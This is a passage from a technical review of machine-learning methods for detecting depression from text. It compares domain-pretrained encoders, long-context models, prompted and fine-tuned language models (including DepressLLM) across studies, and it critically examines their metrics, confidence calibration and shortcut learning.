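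The best evidence for domain pretraining comes from *ReDepress* (Agarwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a study of relapse in 204 Reddit users who had reported a diagnosis of depression and later a recovery. Three clinical psychologists read each person's posts from the 18 months after the reported recovery and judged that 83 had relapsed. They also labelled every post for four habits of thought that psychologists link to depression: attention bias, interpretation bias, memory bias and rumination. After fine-tuning, MentalBERT reproduced all four labels more accurately than BERT, by eight percentage points for attention bias and by two or three for the others. The posts came from people active in r/depression, one of the forums MentalBERT was trained on.

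The advantage disappeared on relapse itself. The team embedded each post and trained a second network on each user's posts in order. With text alone, general-purpose MPNet embeddings gave an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for MentalRoBERTa and 0.81 for MentalBERT. Adding the habits of thought as extra inputs raised MPNet to 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that domain-adapted encoders suit clear diagnostic differences better than the subtle signs of relapse. However, if the test set was about a fifth of the users, each person accounts for more than two percentage points, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.81 is two people. The posts also seem to end with the one that revealed the relapse, so the network may partly have been detecting that disclosure.

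### Interviews longer than the encoder's input

BERT, RoBERTa and their mental-health versions accept at most 512 tokens, while an average DAIC-WOZ interview has about 2,750. The models have this limit because they compare every token with every other one, so an input five times as long takes about 25 times as many comparisons. MentalBERT's pretraining used pieces of text of only 128 tokens.

The simplest solution is to cut the text off at 512 tokens, which keeps less than a fifth of the average interview. DAIC-WOZ interviews open with neutral questions, so the part that is kept may mention few symptoms. Another solution is to divide the interview into chunks, score each one and combine the scores. If six chunks get probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.35, so a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the person, but taking the highest value would. In training, each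 chunk is given the label of the whole person, so a passage about a depressed participant's favourite film counts as an example of depression. Choosing which passages to keep may help. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (2025) reports an advantage for shorter, focused segments.

A third option is an encoder built for long texts, such as Longformer, which can take inputs of 4,096 tokens because it compares each token mainly with its neighbours. In *Domain-specific Continued Pretraining of Language Models for Capturing Long Context*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Longformer further on the MentalBERT corpus to produce MentalLongformer. They then gave both models increasing amounts of each CLPsych user's tweets, which typically total more than 2,500 tokens.

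| Input length (tokens) | Longformer, F1 | MentalLongformer, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 63.4 | 54.9 |
| 1,024 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| 2,048 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| 3,072 | 62.5 | 71.0 |
| 4,096 | 75.5 | 76.3 |

Longer input raised Longformer's score by 12 points and MentalLongformer's by 21, although the dip at 3,072 tokens shows how noisy these scores are. Domain pretraining mattered far less, raising F1 by an average of 0.02 points across the eight datasets on which the team tested both versions. For interviews, an encoder that can process the whole text is therefore a better choice than one pretrained on Reddit.

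ModernBERT, a newer redesign of BERT, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough for most interviews in full. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) and *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) describe versions further pretrained on biomedical and clinical text. Given ClinicalBERT's record on social media, a researcher who wants to classify patients' own words should test plain ModernBERT alongside these versions.

### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted models

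General chat models initially scored well below MentalRoBERTa. In Ji and colleagues' 2023 comparison, ChatGPT with the best of six prompts had an F1 of 83.1 on Depression_Reddit, compared with 94.2 for MentalRoBERTa. On CLPsych, the scores were 58.2 and 69.7. Later tests have mostly found gaps too, but their size depends heavily on what the labels represent.

Agarwal and colleagues asked three open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters to label the four habits of thought, without giving them examples. They did not ask any prompted model to predict relapse. The published F1 scores appear to use different averages for the encoders and the prompted models, so this table compares accuracy. The second column is calculated from the label counts in the full dataset.

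| Habit of thought | Always choosing the commonest label | BERT | MentalBERT | MentalRoBERTa | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention bias | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Interpretation bias | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Memory bias | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Rumination | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

For attention bias, Llama 3.1 70B nearly matched the fine-tuned encoders. It did worst on interpretation bias, which the psychologists found in only one post in seven. A fine-tuned encoder learns from the training labels how rare the bias is, while a prompted model is not trained on those labels and can apply a stricter or looser standard than the psychologists did. Agreement among all three psychologists was also low, between 0.17 and 0.39 for the four habits on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

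*Depression subtype classification from social media posts* (AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas, 2026) reports a much larger gap between prompted models and fine-tuned encoders on a benchmark of 14,983 tweets. The task was to sort each tweet into one of six categories: postpartum, major, bipolar, psychotic or atypical depression, or none. Five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters received one example of each category, and each model's answers to five versions of the prompt were combined by vote. Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.77, while nine fine-tuned encoders scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The benchmark did not include MentalBERT, but it did include encoders pretrained on tweets, which did no better than general ones. BERTweet-large scored 0.956, and RoBERTa-large, a general model of the same size, scored 0.957.

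The way the tweets were labelled explains much of the result. Nusrat, Shahzad and Jamal (2024), who describe the dataset in *Multi Class Depression Detection Through Tweets using Artificial Intelligence*, searched Twitter for keywords linked to each type of depression and then labelled the tweets using the same kind of word list. An encoder can learn the list from thousands of training examples, but a prompted model isn't given the list and has to judge from one tweet whether a stranger's depression is bipolar or atypical, which no psychiatrist could do. AlSaad and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders may have picked up such cues. Their breakdown by category is also hard to interpret, because the published counts imply that the test set contains 28% of the tweets without depression but only 15% of the bipolar ones, which shouldn't happen in a split that preserves the proportions.

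*Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (Li, Barata and colleagues, 2026) used better labels, the expert annotations in *ReDSM5*. The task was to identify which of the nine DSM symptoms a sentence was about. The test set had 324 sentences from posts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Trained on labelled sentences | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Time for all 324 sentences |
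|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa | Yes | 0.919 | 0.878 | 0.4 seconds |
| DeepSeek (14 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.918 | 0.891 | 292 seconds |
| DeepSeek, zero-shot | No | 0.809 | 0.762 | 3,240 seconds |
| DeepSeek, few-shot | No | 0.781 | 0.758 | 3,966 seconds |
| MedGemma 4B, zero-shot | No | 0.716 | 0.684 | 156 seconds |

After fine-tuning, a small encoder and a generative model about a hundred times its size were equally accurate. Li and colleagues' sentence encoder reached 0.934, but its lead over MentalRoBERTa in macro-F1 could be due to chance. They did not test plain RoBERTa, so pretraining on forums may have added little to MentalRoBERTa's score. The fine-tuned encoders still needed labelled examples of each symptom. MentalRoBERTa found only a third of the sentences about slowed or restless movement, the rarest symptom, and DeBERTa, a general encoder, scored an F1 of zero on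 it in one run.

The order changed when the models had to judge whether the symptom was present. A sentence such as "I'm sleeping fine again" is about sleep but reports no problem. About three-quarters of the test sentences were labeled "present", so answering "present" every time would give an accuracy of about 0.75. Li and colleagues' two fine-tuned encoders answered "present" almost every time, and their average F1 for absent symptoms was 0.12 and 0.20. DeepSeek reached 0.47 with no training. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 0.71, because it also marked as absent many symptoms that the annotators had marked as present. The encoders' poor detection of absent symptoms is a serious weakness for screening, because people in interviews often deny symptoms when asked about them.

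### Whether a small encoder is still worth training

The clearest advantage of these encoders is speed. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, MentalRoBERTa would need about 21 minutes to process a million sentences, and zero-shot DeepSeek would need about 116 days on the same equipment. This difference matters for monitoring social media, but hardly for a clinic with 30 patients a day. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*, Xian, Ni and Wang (2025) paid $1.72 to run GPT-4o on all their English interviews and $0.08 to run DeepSeek-V3, less than two cents per interview in either case.

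Local use is a stronger argument for these encoders, because some data cannot be sent to an outside service. The licence for Kua and colleagues' essays forbids it, which ruled out every commercial model. Open generative models can also run locally, but those small enough for a phone do badly without further training. In *Menta* (2025), the best of nine such models averaged 47% accuracy over six tasks on depression, stress and suicidal thoughts, some with more than two classes. Models with about one billion parameters often failed to answer in the requested format.

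A downloaded encoder keeps the same weights until its owner changes them, so a threshold set this year still applies next year. A commercial provider may withdraw or replace a model at any time. An encoder's classifier also gives graded probabilities, but prompted models can now do this too. Xian and colleagues asked GPT-4o and three other models to write a probability for each label, and all four had AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83 on the English interviews.

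Fine-tuning an encoder requires labelled data, however, which a prompted general model doesn't need. The scoping review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* found that fine-tuning was considered crucial for accuracy in most studies of free text. But labelled interviews are scarce, and with only 107 for training, none of Merzougui and colleagues' fine-tuned models matched a prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompted models that did worse than encoders in 2025 and 2026 were also far weaker than the best ones now available. GPT-5.5, for example, reached about 97% accuracy in Kim and colleagues' easy Reddit test, which did not include a fine-tuned encoder.

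Fine-tuning an encoder therefore still makes sense for a team with thousands of labelled texts, a fixed definition of what it wants to find, and a reason to keep the data in-house. The case for starting from MentalBERT or MentalRoBERTa is much weaker. Researchers can try both for free, but a fair comparison requires training plain RoBERTa on the same data and repeating both runs several times. Companies have a further reason to prefer RoBERTa, because the licence for the two mental-health models permits only non-commercial use and RoBERTa's has no such restriction.

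## Fine-tuning generative models, and all methods compared on the same people

Researchers can fine-tune generative models as well as encoders. The model keeps the broad knowledge of a chat model and also learns from a particular dataset's labels. In a Korean study that tried all four methods on the same 740 people, fine-tuned generative models clearly did best. Other tests have found smaller gains or none. The gain seems to depend on how openly people talk about their symptoms and how many labelled cases the researchers have.

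### Training a model to give the right answer

In instruction fine-tuning, the researcher turns each labelled case into an instruction, a text and the answer the model should give. For depression, the instruction might ask for the speaker's PHQ-9 total, the text might be an interview transcript, and the answer would be the total from that person's questionnaire, such as "12". Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentaLLaMA*, write the training goal as a sum over all cases and all tokens of each answer, which the program tries to make as large as possible:

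sum of ln P(answer token | instruction, text and earlier answer tokens)

Fine-tuning uses the same next-word prediction as pretraining, but applies it only to the answer. As in BERT's training, the penalty is high when the model gives the right token a low probability.

An encoder needs a new classification layer for each task, whereas a generative model writes its answer using its existing vocabulary. One generative model can therefore learn several tasks at once, with the instruction specifying the question.

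### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes far more memory than running it, because the training program has to store extra numbers for every weight it changes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory and that many of the studies below use.

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal representation of the text. Low-rank adaptation leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

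W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher chooses the rank r, usually a small number such as 8 or 16, and the constant α, which scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model's behavior is unchanged.

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, so the program trains 131,072 weights for that matrix, 0.8% of the original number.

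The saving limits what the correction can do. With a rank of 1, for example, B might be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (0.1, 0, −0.2). Their product is a table of nine numbers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

Every row is a multiple of A, so the program can't adjust the nine numbers independently. Hu and colleagues expected that adapting a model to a new task would need only simple corrections like this, and their results support the idea. On eight general language tests, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained weights, compared with 86.4 when other researchers trained all 125 million. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can train as few as 0.01% of them. It cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file of learned weights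 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

After training, the researcher can add the correction to W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. A later variant, QLoRA, also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes. Both methods can still overfit, because training even 0.5% of an eight-billion-weight model means adjusting 40 million weights, and many depression datasets have only a few hundred people.

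### The first fine-tuned models

In *Mental-LLM*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two open models, Alpaca and FLAN-T5, on six tasks from four sets of annotated Reddit posts. Two of the tasks were about depression and the others about stress and suicide risk. The best fine-tuned models' balanced accuracy, averaged over all six tasks, was 10.9 percentage points above GPT-3.5 and 4.8 points above GPT-4, each with its best prompt. They did about as well as MentalRoBERTa, which is less than a fiftieth of their size but had to be trained separately for each task. The fine-tuned Alpaca and FLAN-T5 models could each handle all six.

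Yang and colleagues wanted a model that would also explain its answers. They collected 105,000 training examples from ten datasets, most of them from Reddit, but hardly any came with explanations. Experts wrote 350 explanations, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from each post and its label. They then fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 on these examples and called them MentaLLaMA. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, matched or approached the best fine-tuned encoders on seven of the ten test sets.

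MentaLLaMA's explanations are weak evidence of how it reached its answer, though they may read well. It learned from justifications that ChatGPT wrote after seeing the label. It also writes its label before its reasoning, so the reasoning can't have influenced the label. Some of the training labels were poor too. On a Twitter dataset whose labels came from grouping forums, ChatGPT agreed with less than 70% of the labels it was given, and experts had to check the disagreements manually.

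Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, used Korean diaries instead of public posts. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and a sensitivity of 0.929 without fine-tuning, which implies a specificity of 0.759. After fine-tuning, specificity was 0.955 and accuracy 0.902. The fine-tuned model raised far fewer false alarms, but these figures don't establish that it was a better screen, because accuracy and specificity can both improve while a model misses more of the depressed writers.

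*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* describes a 2024 study by Ohse and colleagues that compared BERT, Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on clinical interviews. Among the models without fine-tuning, GPT-4 did best, but it did not outperform a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The review also cites Kallstenius and colleagues' study of social media posts, where traditional classifiers using carefully designed text features did better than GPT-4o mini, with or without fine-tuning.

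### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning with one model

Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of training. Kermani, Perez-Rosas and Metsis (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of LLM Strategies for Mental Health Text Analysis*, used Llama 3 8B throughout. The task was to sort Reddit posts from the SWMH collection into depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicidal ideation. They tried four methods:

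- Zero-shot prompting gave the model only the categories and the post.
- Few-shot prompting added two randomly chosen examples of each category.
- Retrieval-augmented generation used embeddings to find the three training posts most similar to the new one, and put them in the prompt.
- Fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation with a rank of 64 and one pass through about 34,800 labelled posts.

| Method | Accuracy, all categories | Macro-F1 | Precision, depression | Recall, depression | F1, depression |
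|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Zero-shot | 68% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Retrieval | 56% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Few-shot | 45% | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

For depression, fine-tuning improved precision and slightly reduced recall. Without fine-tuning, the model labelled too many posts as depression, though those labels may often have been sensible readings of the text. The label in SWMH is the forum where the post appeared, so a post about weeks of low mood counts as "bipolar" if its author posted it in the bipolar forum. A fine-tuned model can learn what people typically post in each forum, which probably explains part of its 12-point lead in accuracy.

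Retrieval did worse than giving the model no examples. Its accuracy was 64% when it found highly relevant posts and 31% when it found poor ones. The exact figures need some caution, because retrieval's overall accuracy of 56% is higher than its recall for any of the four categories, which was at most 53%. Overall accuracy is an average of those recalls, weighted by category size, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Yang and colleagues list a fifth category, "none", for the same dataset, which may explain the discrepancy.

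When Kermani and colleagues also sorted tweets into six emotions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 49% to 91%. They attribute this larger gain partly to a larger training set, but the emotion dataset has only 20,000 tweets, while the other dataset has 54,412 posts. A likelier reason is that the distinction between emotions such as "love" and "joy" is a convention of the dataset, so a model can learn it only from labelled examples.

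### Interviews with clinicians' labels

*AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (2025) uses a harder and more realistic test. In the study, 553 American adults answered five questions about the previous day, a difficult experience, how they coped with it, another unpleasant event and a good one. None of the questions was about depression. The labels came from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, a semi-structured diagnostic interview.

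The main results list accuracy, recall and F1 for each model. Approximate counts calculated from these scores imply that the models were not all tested on the same people. The zero-shot scores match the whole dataset, while the trained models' scores match two smaller test groups.

| Model | Depressed people found | False positives | F1 | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, zero-shot | 23 of 81 | 17 of about 474 | 0.380 | 0.62 |
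| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 75 of 80 | about 424 of 473 | 0.259 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 6 of 18 | 20 of 93 | 0.273 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa embeddings with a small neural network | 5 of 14 | 13 of 86 | 0.313 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 11 of 14 | 33 of 86 | 0.379 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy, 86.5%, but flagging nobody would have given about 85%. Its F1 was almost identical to the fine-tuned RoBERTa's, although RoBERTa found most of the depressed people and GPT-4.1 Mini missed most of them. Fine-tuning stopped Llama from flagging nearly everyone, but the fine-tuned model missed two-thirds of the depressed people in its test group.

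The study fine-tuned both models with low-rank adaptation and tried three ranks for each. At ranks of 8, 16 and 32, RoBERTa identified 12, 4 and 11 of the 14 depressed people. There is no good reason for the middle rank to do so much worse, so these differences are probably due to chance, and the best rank's result is likely an overestimate. The training set had only about 65 depressed people, which may not be enough to teach a generative model much. The paper concludes that language models can improve substantially on self-report questionnaires, but it did not compare them with a questionnaire.

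Scores look much better when the interview asks about symptoms directly. In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate nine of the ten Montgomery–Åsberg symptoms from 0 to 6. They left out apparent sadness, which a clinician judges partly from the patient's face and posture. Despite the title, the model is a German BERT encoder, and the team fine-tuned all 110 million of its weights. For each rating, the model received only the part of the interview about that symptom, including the clinician's questions.

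The model's average error was 0.83 points. It gave the clinicians' exact score in 35% to 49% of cases, depending on the symptom, and came within one point in 79% to 88%. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6, always answering 3 gives an average error of 1.7 points and comes within one point 43% of the time, so the model had learned a good deal. The 75% reduction in errors that Weber and colleagues report is less informative, because it compares the trained model with an untrained version that answered 0 to everything.

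Two features of the test probably made it easier. The 65 real interviews had too few examples of some scores, so the team added 61 synthetic ones, written by researchers or with ChatGPT, and used them in both training and testing. A text written to illustrate a particular score is likely to show it more clearly than a patient would. Also, 21 of the 44 patients gave two interviews, and the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data. Weber and colleagues respond that the interviews were four to five weeks apart and reflected different clinical states. That reduces the problem, but patients keep their habits of speech, and some symptoms will not have changed.

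### DepressLLM and the summing of probabilities

Moon and colleagues had far more labelled cases, and they tested prompting, embeddings, mental-health encoders and fine-tuned generative models on the same people. Each of their 3,699 participants described a joyful and a painful memory and completed the PHQ-9. The team used 80% of the transcripts for training and kept 740 for testing. At a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10, about 112 of the 740 people in the test set would count as depressed.

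They fine-tuned several OpenAI models through OpenAI's own service and three open models with low-rank adaptation at a rank of 16, using QLoRA for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed every model to classify the transcript into one of the PHQ-9 scores from 0 to 27, with the person's actual total as the correct answer. They call the resulting models DepressLLM.

A model trained this way gives a probability for every possible total. Since a person has exactly one total, Moon and colleagues can add up the probabilities of all totals from 10 to 27 to get the chance of a positive screen, as explained earlier. Using the whole distribution can change both the decision and the ranking. Suppose the model gives two people these probabilities (invented, with all other totals at zero):

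| | p(3) | p(6) | p(8) | p(11) | p(14) | Most probable total | P(5 or more) | P(10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Person B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 |

Taking the most probable total would give both people a 3, so they would seem equally healthy. A's sum is well above B's, and A is flagged at a cutoff of 5. The same output works for any cutoff, whereas a model trained on yes-or-no labels has to be retrained if the cutoff changes.

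Some models write a two-digit number as two tokens. For these, Moon and colleagues multiply the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second digit given the first. If "1" has a probability of 0.4 and "2" follows it with probability 0.25, then p(12) = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

Moon and colleagues suggest that training on totals helps the model capture small differences in severity. The training penalty doesn't directly reward this, because it depends only on the probability of the exact total. If a person's total is 12 and the model gives 12 a probability of 0.30, the penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.70 is on 11 and 13 or on 0. The model has to learn from many cases that people with totals of 11 and 12 talk alike. Adding up the probabilities then includes the probability on nearby totals, which didn't affect the penalty.

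### Results on the same 740 people

The table gives the results at a cutoff of 10, with one or two examples of each method. Scores for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Model | AUC | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | GPT-4.5 | 0.749 | 0.310 |
| Embeddings with XGBoost | text-embedding-3-large | 0.762 | 0.218 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | MentalBERT | 0.735 | 0.220 |
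| Fine-tuned encoder | MentalRoBERTa | 0.748 | 0.255 |
| Fine-tuned generative model | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.828 | 0.363 |
| Fine-tuned generative model | GPT-4o | 0.846 | 0.431 |

The first four AUCs are within 0.03 of each other. With about 112 depressed people in the test, an AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so their order could be due to chance. The fine-tuned generative models scored well above all four. This comparison was fairer to prompting than Lho and colleagues' test of GPT-4o against embeddings, because the prompted models here gave a total from 0 to 27 instead of only a yes or no. MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa may have been at a disadvantage, since they were trained on English-language forums and the speakers here were Korean.

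MentaLLaMA, which the team used without further training, performed poorly. In 303 of the 740 cases it did not follow the instruction or gave no clear classification. On the rest, its Matthews correlation was 0.075, close to guessing. Its earlier training was on answering certain questions about social media posts, and this didn't generalize to a new instruction and spoken memories.

The effect of training is clearest when the same model appears with and without it:

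| Base model | AUC, zero-shot | AUC, fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.646 | 0.828 | 0.182 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.663 | 0.810 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.706 | 0.815 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.724 | 0.835 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.846 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.739 | 0.830 | 0.091 |

Fine-tuning improved every model, and the two weakest improved most. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC shrank from 0.093 to 0.036. GPT-3.5 with fine-tuning ranked above GPT-4.5 without it, much as Ohse and colleagues had found with the previous generation of models.

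Part of the gain comes from how Moon and colleagues read the answer, because they summed probabilities only for the fine-tuned models. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on yes-or-no labels and scored it from the probabilities of those two answers, which gave an AUC of 0.807. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 0.083 of GPT-4.1's total gain of 0.111, and switching to total scores and summing their probabilities accounts for the other 0.028. The paper's text puts this second part at 0.050, which doesn't match its table. Nobody has reported what summing would do on these narratives for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, so some of the 0.028 might be available without fine-tuning.

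All the models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. A current model might do better without training, although zero-shot AUC rose by only 0.086 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5.

### Why training helped more with memories than with interviews

Moon and colleagues tested DepressLLM without retraining it on two other groups, the 265 Korean workers who had recorded their mood and stress for two weeks and the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ. The table compares GPT-4.1 before and after fine-tuning on the memories.

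| Test data | People (with 10 or more) | AUC, zero-shot | AUC, fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories, held-out people | 740 (about 112) | 0.724 | 0.835 | 0.111 |
| Mood and stress recordings | 265 (46) | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.046 |
| DAIC-WOZ interviews | 189 (57) | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

On DAIC-WOZ, the difference between the trained and untrained model is far too small to be meaningful. The version trained on yes-or-no labels scored 0.861, slightly worse than the untrained model.

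One explanation is that DAIC-WOZ participants say more about their symptoms. Moon and colleagues list phrases that DepressLLM marked as important, and those from DAIC-WOZ include "difficulty sleeping" and statements about diagnosis and therapy. A general model can already relate these to a PHQ-8 score without fine-tuning. A person remembering a wedding or a bereavement may say nothing about the past two weeks, so a model has to rely on less obvious patterns, which it can learn only from labelled cases.

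The separate results for the two memories support this. They come from models that read only the joyful memory, only the painful one, or both:

| Model | AUC, joyful memory | AUC, painful memory | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.588 | 0.662 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.578 | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| Embeddings with XGBoost | 0.742 | 0.726 | 0.762 |

Prompting GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worked very poorly on the joyful memories, but a classifier trained on embeddings did as well on those as on the painful ones. The way people described good times evidently contained a signal that prompting missed, though it is unclear what that signal is. The dataset mixes hospital patients with healthy volunteers, so a trained classifier might partly rely on signs that someone is a patient, such as references to a ward or a long illness. That would help on new people from the same two hospitals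 but might not help elsewhere.

The small gain on DAIC-WOZ may also have a simpler cause. DepressLLM was trained on Korean memories, which differ greatly from American interviews in language, culture and format. The workers' recordings are closer to the training data, since they come from the same research group and country, and the gain there was in between. Both explanations predict the same order of results, so this study can't separate them.

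Training on DAIC-WOZ itself would be a better test, but Merzougui and colleagues had only 107 interviews for fine-tuning, and their fine-tuned models did not beat the best prompted one. On E-DAIC, an untrained model's scores have ranked people better than a trained classifier did. These results fit the idea that training adds little when people state their symptoms, but a shortage of training data could also explain them. Fine-tuning Llama on about 440 of the American clinical conversations helped very little, so indirect questions alone don't guarantee a gain from training.

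### Confident predictions

DepressLLM's summed probability also provides the confidence measure described earlier, which runs from 0 (undecided) to 1 (certain). A clinic could act only on confident predictions and assess everyone else in another way. Moon and colleagues tested this with one of their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on the 740 people. They used a cutoff of 5 instead of 10, so "depressed" here includes people with mild symptoms.

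| Minimum confidence | Share of people kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone) | 100% | 72.8% |
| 0.50 | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.95 | 11.5% | 92.9% |

At a cutoff of 5, calling everyone healthy would be right for about 62% of the participants, so an accuracy of 72.8% is modest. The 92.9% accuracy is much better but applies to only 85 people, 79 of whom the model classified correctly. The other 655 would still need a questionnaire or another assessment.

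The model was also somewhat overconfident. A confidence of at least 0.95 means the summed probability is at least 0.975 or at most 0.025. If those probabilities were accurate, the model would make at most about two errors in 85 cases, but it made six. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage worked far worse. Performance fell when the team kept only the cases with high stated confidence.

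### The psychiatrists' review of 16 errors

The review of confident errors used a different version of the model, which also wrote an explanation after each score. At the same PHQ-9 cutoff of 5, this version made 16 errors with a confidence of at least 0.95. In 12 of them, it predicted depression in someone whose total was below 5, and in the other four, it missed someone with a total of 5 or more. Only one of those four people scored as high as 10.

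Both psychiatrists agreed with the model's prediction in 12 of the 16 cases, and Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that confident predictions may sometimes be closer to clinical reality than the questionnaire. The paper does not report blinding, or whether the psychiatrists recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's explanation and the PHQ-9 score. They also reviewed only errors, with no correct predictions among them. Reviewers who know that the prediction differs from the questionnaire result, and see a persuasive explanation only for the prediction, may well favour the prediction.

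Individual cases give a further reason for doubt. One woman, whose PHQ-9 total was 2, spoke about the death of her son fifteen years earlier, and the model predicted a score of 10. The psychiatrists judged her to be depressed, but commented that a bereaved mother would be expected to use words of distress and that the model had given them too much weight. Another participant, whose PHQ-9 total was 1, described past suicide attempts and childhood trauma, and the model predicted 24. The psychiatrists again agreed with the model, but noted that the narrative contained little about current mood.

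The PHQ-9 covers the last two weeks, but the researchers had asked these people for a painful memory. Someone who describes a terrible experience from years ago may be well now, in which case the questionnaire is right and the model and the psychiatrists are wrong. Other participants may have understated their symptoms on the questionnaire. Rereading the transcripts can't settle which explanation applies to each person, though an interview could have.

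The psychiatrists also disagreed about severity. They chose the same grade for only three of the ten people they both considered depressed despite a negative questionnaire result. The same psychiatrist gave the higher grade in all seven other cases. In one of the four cases where they disagreed about whether the person was depressed at all, the participant had described panic attacks and past hopelessness. One psychiatrist judged that person normal and the other severely depressed.

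### What fine-tuning costs

Labelled data is usually the main expense of fine-tuning. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026) argues that fine-tuned models are still hard to use widely because they need very large samples and technical skills that most clinicians lack, and because researchers have to build a new model for each condition. Instruction fine-tuning on several tasks at once, as in *Mental-LLM*, reduces the need for separate models but still requires labels for every task.

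Computing is less of an obstacle than it was. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned their open models on a type of graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which many universities have. Their fine-tuned Phi-4 had an AUC of 0.828, only 0.018 below the best OpenAI model, and a hospital could run it without sending patients' words to an outside company. Collecting the 2,959 training narratives was much harder. Each participant had to talk about both memories for at least three minutes and fill in a PHQ-9, and the two hospitals needed more than three years to gather the full dataset.

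## What in the text drives the prediction

A program may flag a depressed person because she described weeks of low mood, or because of a feature of the interview that happens to correlate with depression in that dataset. Machine learning researchers call the second case shortcut learning. A shortcut keeps working as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data, so an ordinary test score doesn't reveal it. The best-documented shortcut in depression screening relies on the interviewer's questions.

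### Reading the answer off the interviewer's questions

Ellie, the virtual interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, asks participants whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and whether therapy helps. A model given only Ellie's side of the transcript can therefore detect that the participant said yes. People with a past diagnosis are more likely to score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so the follow-up questions predict the label.

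Suppose that 30 of 100 participants are depressed, and that 24 of these 30 report a past diagnosis, as do 10 of the other 70 (the numbers are invented). Ellie asks only these 34 people about therapy. A program that flags everyone who gets the therapy question has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.86, without using anything the participants said. If interviewers at a clinic ask everyone about therapy, the same program flags everyone.

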